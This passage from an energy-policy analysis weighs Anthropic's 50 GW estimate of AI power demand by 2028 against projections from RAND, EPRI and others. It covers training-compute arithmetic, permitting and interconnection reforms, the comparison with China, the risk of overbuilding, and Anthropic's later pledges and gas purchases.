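The larger problem is the step from training to the total, because the result depends on training's share of AI power.

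| Training's share of AI power | Basis | Total if training takes 20–25 GW |
|---|---|---|
| One half | Anthropic's minimum for inference | 40–50 GW |
| One third | Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 | 60–75 GW |
| One quarter | Berkeley's trend, read off for 2028 | 80–100 GW |

Epoch AI divides AI's power roughly equally among training, inference and experiments, which developers run to find better methods. Anthropic's estimate doesn't count experiments separately. The last row assumes that training's share falls steadily, reaching 25% in 2028 and the 20% that Smith and colleagues expect in 2030. On that assumption, AI would need nearly as much capacity in 2028 as the laboratory's update implies for all American data centers.

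More likely, Anthropic's figure for training is too high. If AI has 50 GW in 2028 and a quarter of it goes to training, five companies would average 2.5 GW each for all their training. That is half of what Anthropic expects a single run to need, and close to EPRI's forecast for the largest run. The 50 GW total could then be right even if nobody uses 5 GW to train a model.

### How much computing recent Claude models took

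In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gave evidence about Anthropic's training runs in reply to an OpenAI proposal for limits on AI development. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications) to train. EPRI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 4 × 10^26.

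The power this requires depends on the chips and on how long the run lasts. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. EPRI assumes 1,500 watts of data center capacity for each H100 and finds that training runs typically achieve 30% to 40% of the chips' maximum speed. For a 1 GW data center:

chips = 1,000,000,000 watts ÷ 1,500 watts ≈ 667,000

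operations per second = 667,000 × 989 trillion × 0.3 to 0.4 ≈ 2.0 to 2.6 × 10^20

time for 10^26 operations ≈ 380,000 to 510,000 seconds, or 4.4 to 5.9 days

A 1 GW site could train one of these models in less than a week. Colossus, the xAI data center where Grok 3 was made, had a capacity of 150 MW at the time and could have trained one in four to six weeks. Newer chips would need less power for the same work. If 5 GW of H100s ran for 100 days, a typical length for a large run, they would do about 10^28 operations, at least a hundred times as many as most of the 2026 Claude models took.

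The largest models may be exceptions. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum thread, Vladimir Nesov argues that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models probably took more than 10^26 operations. He guesses that a still larger model, whose training he says Anthropic has delayed until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27. That would occupy 1 GW of H100s for two to three months, so the run would not need the 2 GW Anthropic predicted for 2027 unless the company wanted to finish it sooner. An earlier LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, projected 2 × 10^28 operations for a leading model in 2028, which would occupy 5 GW of H100s for six to eight months. Based on these outsiders' guesses, a 5 GW run would make sense if training resumed its earlier growth.

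Anthropic also has unreleased models. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, Kaplan's charts include three of them, from August, September and November 2026, and the last is well ahead of the company's best public model. Anthropic stated the 10^26 limit only for released models. Other companies may also need more computing for similar results. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes the company's training is more efficient than its competitors'.

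Still, the disclosure weakens the assumption in *Build AI in America* that better models will require ever larger training runs. McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and he expects AI systems that do research to speed up progress further without much larger runs. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, has also produced large gains. The operation count includes this stage, according to backslashN, so Anthropic did not keep the number low by leaving it out.

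More efficient training does not necessarily reduce total power demand. EPRI points out that algorithms had been cutting the computing needed for a given result by about two thirds a year while developers kept spending more on training. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released an unusually efficient model in early 2025, the large American cloud companies all announced bigger AI investments. Anthropic's spending on computing has roughly quadrupled each year, even though most of its released models took relatively little to train.

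At EPRI's hardware prices, five days on a 1 GW site would cost about $100 million, or 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Even if the true cost were several times higher, the final training runs for most of Anthropic's released models would account for a small part of its power use. The rest goes to serving customers, running experiments and training larger or unreleased models. If those uses grow, the United States could need 50 GW even if no training run uses 5 GW.

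## How the estimates are used in energy policy

Anthropic uses its 50 GW estimate to argue that the federal government should help developers build faster. RAND uses its projection to warn that companies may build abroad if power runs short in the United States. Critics answer that high forecasts lead utilities to build power plants that other customers have to pay for. Much of this dispute is about things neither estimate measures, such as where the demand will appear and who will pay for the plants if it doesn't.

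### Permits by 2026

Anthropic wants permits by 2026 because a training site that opens in 2028 may take two years to build, and developers need every permit except the approval to connect to the grid before they can start construction. The data center, its power plants and its transmission lines each need their own environmental reviews and local zoning decisions, which often take years.

Anthropic's main remedy is to build AI data centers on federal land. A developer would lease a site from the Defense or Energy Department and draw power from plants on other federal land nearby, mostly in the West. State and local zoning would not apply, but the project would need a review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. The government can speed up its own reviews, and Anthropic suggests that agencies study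 the general effects of AI data centers before anyone picks a site, reuse earlier studies, and create exemptions for projects important to national security.

For power lines, Anthropic proposes that the Energy Department become a partner in some projects, which would let the department approve them in place of state regulators. In support, Anthropic says the United States built just 55 miles of high-voltage lines in 2023, compared with an average of 1,700 miles a year in the early 2010s. The 55-mile figure came from the consultancy Grid Strategies, but its later *National Load Growth Report 2025* gives 322 miles for 2023 and 888 for 2024, about half the earlier average. Construction is still slow, but less so than the 55-mile figure suggests.

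Anthropic also wants utilities to connect new power plants in two to three years instead of four to six. Utilities could study more projects together, auction places in the queue, or give priority to industrial customers that agree to use less power on days of peak demand. As a last resort, the president could require a connection under the Defense Production Act, or the energy secretary could use emergency powers to order temporary connections, with the order renewed every 90 days. Anthropic concedes that such orders could be politically and operationally difficult. The orders could also push other projects back in the queue.

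The schedule is reasonable, but much of its urgency comes from the projected 5 GW training sites, the weakest part of Anthropic's estimate. Developers can place inference where the grid has spare capacity. If the largest training run of 2028 needs 1 to 2 GW, as EPRI expects, few projects would justify emergency powers.

Federal land may also help less than Anthropic hoped. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) rated 22 sites, 17 of which belong to the Energy Department, and found moderate potential at most of them. The three best were Stargate and the department's Pantex site, both in Texas, and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri. None is in the western states that Anthropic favored. *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* (Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues, 2025)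 advised the Energy Department to use existing power plants and grid connections, because little new grid infrastructure can be ready before 2030. The most feasible single site it identified, the Rockport power plant in Indiana, could provide about 4.2 GW by 2030. Anthropic expected one training run to need more than that by 2028.

Faster permits would not shorten the wait for equipment. Anthropic reports that American manufacturers take about three years to deliver transformers and circuit breakers. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* examines how shortages of such equipment could keep the grid from meeting AI's demand by 2030.

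### China and the risk of relocation

Anthropic says that China added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States. Both figures are nameplate capacity, and Anthropic took the Chinese one from a report on record additions of solar and wind power. Over a year, a solar farm typically produces about a fifth as much electricity as a nuclear plant with the same nameplate capacity, so the 400 GW figure greatly overstates the growth in China's electricity supply.

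The same discount applies to the American figure. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Lovins, 2025) puts solar, wind and storage at 93% of new American capacity in 2025. The ten-to-one ratio may therefore be roughly right even though both numbers are inflated. China is also adding plants that can run at any hour. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, cites China's coal plants and a recent nuclear expansion that no other country has matched.

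The ratio is less useful as evidence about AI, because China's new plants supply its whole economy. China's lead in electricity has also not given it a lead in computing, since about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. Anthropic notes that China has invested billions of dollars in data center hubs, citing an article whose headline figure is $6.1 billion over two years. Anthropic itself plans to spend $50 billion on American data centers, eight times as much.

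China builds faster than the United States. Its construction permits typically take three to six months, which Anthropic attributes to looser standards and to a political system that rewards officials for pushing priority projects through. Anthropic says the United States should not copy that system, so the comparison is of little use for estimating how much time its proposed reforms would save.

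RAND's main concern was that a power shortage could lead American companies to build data centers abroad. Its January 2025 report warned that the country could then lose its competitive advantage and face greater security risks, according to TweakTown. RAND (2025) repeated the warning that September, writing that moving abroad becomes more appealing if companies cannot get "reliable and affordable power".

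Reliability matters much more than price to companies building AI data centers. At $100 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt running all year would cost about $880 million. The hardware and building for that gigawatt cost roughly $32 billion, or $6.4 billion a year over five years. Companies spending that much can afford expensive electricity, but they lose a great deal if their chips sit in a warehouse for lack of a grid connection. Some would go abroad to avoid a wait of several years, and others would install their own gas turbines, as xAI did. So far, the American share of chip sales gives little sign that companies are leaving.

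### How much power the United States could add

RAND's later research covers supply and estimates 82 GW of net available capacity by 2030. According to TechRepublic's breakdown, 33 GW would come from 151 GW of planned grid-side capacity, and 49 GW from 149 GW behind the meter. Most of the planned grid-side additions are in Texas. Some other regions could end the decade with less capacity than they have now because old plants will close.

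The 82 GW is not directly comparable to either estimate of demand because it includes only additions in one country, which have to serve every kind of customer. RAND's 327 GW covers the whole world, and Anthropic's 50 GW includes data centers that are already running.

RAND's demand projection adds 306 GW of AI capacity worldwide between 2025 and 2030. If 72% of that were in the United States, the country would gain about 220 GW, which would draw roughly 154 GW on average at 70% utilization. That is nearly twice the 82 GW, even if none of the 82 GW went to homes and factories. Anthropic's figure of 50 GW by 2028 is much easier to meet. The United States had 20 to 29 GW of AI capacity in mid-2026, so it would need another 21 to 30 GW, with the power available in the right places.

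The Niskanen Center's *The arithmetic of availability* compares supply and demand for all customers combined. It projects that peak demand will grow by 103 to 197 GW between 2025 and 2030, while the grid will gain about 118 GW of capacity available at peak times. That added capacity would cover the low end of the demand range but fall 79 GW short of the high end.

RAND estimates that reforms could add another 92 to 297 GW by 2030. Its researchers started with 66 barriers to expanding supply and selected 17 that the federal government could help remove in time.

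| Type of reform | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits | 16 GW | 54 GW |
| Better interconnection | 65 GW | 130 GW |
| Better use of existing transmission lines | 0 GW | 7 GW |
| Backup and on-site generation | 11 GW | 106 GW |
| Total | 92 GW | 297 GW |

The totals are sums of the rows, so reaching 297 GW would require every type of reform to achieve its maximum at once. RAND notes that the reforms depend on each other, since a quick permit does little for a plant that then waits years for a grid connection. More than a third of the maximum would come from backup and on-site generation, much of it running only when the grid is under stress, which could help on hot afternoons but would not supply a data center all year.

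By the low estimates, interconnection would add far more capacity than any other option. Much of that gain would come from connecting new plants at sites that do not fully use their existing grid connections. Faster permits, the center of Anthropic's proposals, would add at most 54 GW. In its 2025 article, RAND also considered keeping old plants open. Delaying half of the planned retirements would add 22 GW, with some harm to health and the environment.

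### The case against building too much

London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) argues that American utilities are planning for data centers that nobody will build. The consultancy added up forecasts covering 77% of the country's power system and found that they projected 57 GW of growth in data center demand between 2025 and 2030. It then assumed that global production of AI chips would grow by an average of 10.7% a year, from 3.85 million in 2023 to 7.9 million in 2030. At roughly 1,500 to 1,750 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, six years of production would support 63 GW worldwide. The United States would need 90% of the world's new chips to meet its utilities' forecasts, but it accounts for less than half of global demand.

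London Economics International assumed much too little growth in chip production because it relied on forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry, and production of AI chips has grown far faster. Its model allows for about 9 GW of new AI capacity worldwide in 2026, but Epoch AI's figures imply about 10 GW in the first half of the year alone. Newer chip-based forecasts are also higher than the utilities' forecasts, which came to 65 GW for 2030. *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (Walton, 2026) reports that the energy research firm BNEF expects about 118 GW in the United States by 2030.

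The utilities' forecasts could still be inflated in some places. A developer can ask several utilities for power at little cost, often before anyone signs a contract. Utilities have little reason to be skeptical, because regulators let them earn a return on what they build. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) agrees that speculative and duplicate requests exaggerate the need for power. But ITIF, a think tank that generally supports the technology industry, concludes that governments should make it easier for every project to connect rather than restrict data centers.

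RAND bases its projection on chip counts, so duplicate requests cannot inflate it. London Economics International also counts chips to find its limit, so the two use much the same method and differ mainly on growth. RAND projects an increase of about 316 GW between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030, five times the consultancy's 63 GW.

Before building a power plant, a utility in Georgia needs to know whether customers will locate there and how long they will stay, which it can't learn from even a perfect count of chips. The world could install all 327 GW while the Georgia plant stood idle because its intended customer chose Texas. AI servers typically last about five years, while utilities expect to recover the cost of a gas plant over decades.

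Lovins, a longtime advocate of energy efficiency, sees a precedent in the coal industry's claim in 1999 that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. Companies built hundreds of unneeded power plants, and their investors lost money. This time, other electricity customers could share the losses. Where one utility owns both the power plants and the lines, regulators usually let it recover its costs from its remaining customers. In competitive markets, the plants' owners carry more of the risk.

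Some of Lovins's evidence is out of date. In May 2025 Lovins wrote that data centers' share of American electricity had risen only slowly, to 4.5% in 2024. Smith and colleagues estimate that the share rose much faster in 2025. Lovins's proposed remedy would be useful whichever forecast is right. Regulators would require data center developers to guarantee payment for the power they request and back the guarantee with bonds or insurance. An insurer would then have to price the risk that the developer leaves or goes bankrupt, and the developer would pay that price.

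### What Anthropic did next

In February 2026 Anthropic pledged to cover the increases in electricity prices that its data centers cause. It will pay for all the grid upgrades they need and try to bring enough new generation online to match their use. Until that generation is running, it will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raises prices, and pay the difference. It is also investing in systems that reduce its data centers' power use when demand peaks.

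The pledge addresses part of the critics' case. Anthropic will pay for grid upgrades through its monthly electricity charges, but the pledge has no provision for Anthropic leaving before the upgrades are paid off. A bond of the kind Lovins recommends would cover the unpaid balance. The commitments apply directly only to data centers that partners develop for Anthropic's own work. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, Anthropic says only that it is "exploring further ways" to address its effect on prices.

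The pledge repeats the 50 GW figure but omits the 2028 date, and the argument for permits by 2026 depends on that date. The omission may just be loose wording in a short announcement. Anthropic still asked for faster permits, transmission and interconnection.

Anthropic's contracts suggest that it expects to need a lot of power. Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, reports that the company has committed about $901 billion to computing and infrastructure and expects to spend $452 billion of that before 2030. Spread evenly from October 2026, that is about $139 billion a year, which would pay for at most 19 GW at the hardware prices EPRI uses, and less once electricity and cloud providers' profits are included. Even 15 GW would be a large share of the estimated 50 GW for one company, though some of it could be outside the United States.

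Anthropic is also hedging. Its filing for a public share offering describes a plan to reserve data center space early, because buildings take longer, and buy most of the chips later, when it knows how much computing it needs. Chips cost far more than buildings, so this limits its losses if demand is lower than expected. But a utility that had already built a power plant for the site would be protected only if its contract provided for it.

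In the fall of 2026 it emerged that Anthropic was spending $3.4 billion on 1.7 GW of gas generators, which the *Financial Times* called the largest direct purchase of generating equipment by an AI company. Anthropic took over orders that the seller had already placed with Caterpillar, and it should have the generators within two years. *Build AI in America* had suggested that solar, batteries and geothermal might be the most economical sources for training sites in the next few years. It had also called for faster gas permits and for letting developers choose any source, so the purchase is consistent with those recommendations, but it suggests that the company now values speed over the sources it expected to be cheapest.

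The price works out to $2 billion per gigawatt, about 6% of the cost of the data center and its hardware. In its filing, Anthropic warns that gas prices are volatile and that data centers will compete for the same fuel and pipelines. Many others are also choosing gas. Moody's expects American data centers to need 45 GW of new generation through 2030, more than 30 GW of it from gas, according to The Straits Times' *America’s AI boom needs $140b in new power plants, new estimate shows* (2026).

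### Official uses of the numbers

Anthropic had used the 50 GW figure before its July 2025 report. In its March 2025 recommendations to the White House for a national AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) called for an additional 50 GW of power by 2027, according to Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. In the July report, 50 GW was the total capacity AI would need by 2028, and by February 2026 it was the need over several years. An additional 50 GW by 2027 is a much more demanding goal than a total of 50 GW a year later. The number stayed the same while its meaning and date changed, which suggests that it serves partly as a round target.

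The White House published its plan in July 2025. Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations, including faster permits for data centers and energy projects, "reflect" its March submission. That is the company's own reading, and it is better evidence of agreement than of influence, since other organizations also wanted faster permits. The timing also proves little about influence. The Energy Department had offered 16 of its sites for AI data centers by May 2025, after Anthropic's March submission but before its July report recommended using federal land.

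The use of RAND's estimate is easier to trace outside the American government. ITU, a United Nations agency, uses it in its annual report on AI governance, and McGeady, Majkut and colleagues (2025) list RAND's report among the sources for a CSIS policy paper on electricity supply. RAND has also advised the Energy Department directly, through the comments by Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, but this does not show that the department adopted the 327 GW projection.

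Matching numbers are common, so a citation is needed to establish that a law, executive order or Energy Department study relies on either estimate. For example, two other 50 GW figures do not come from Anthropic's estimate of 50 GW for 2028. EPRI forecast 50 GW of American AI capacity for 2030. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the International Energy Agency counted 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of about 50 GW.
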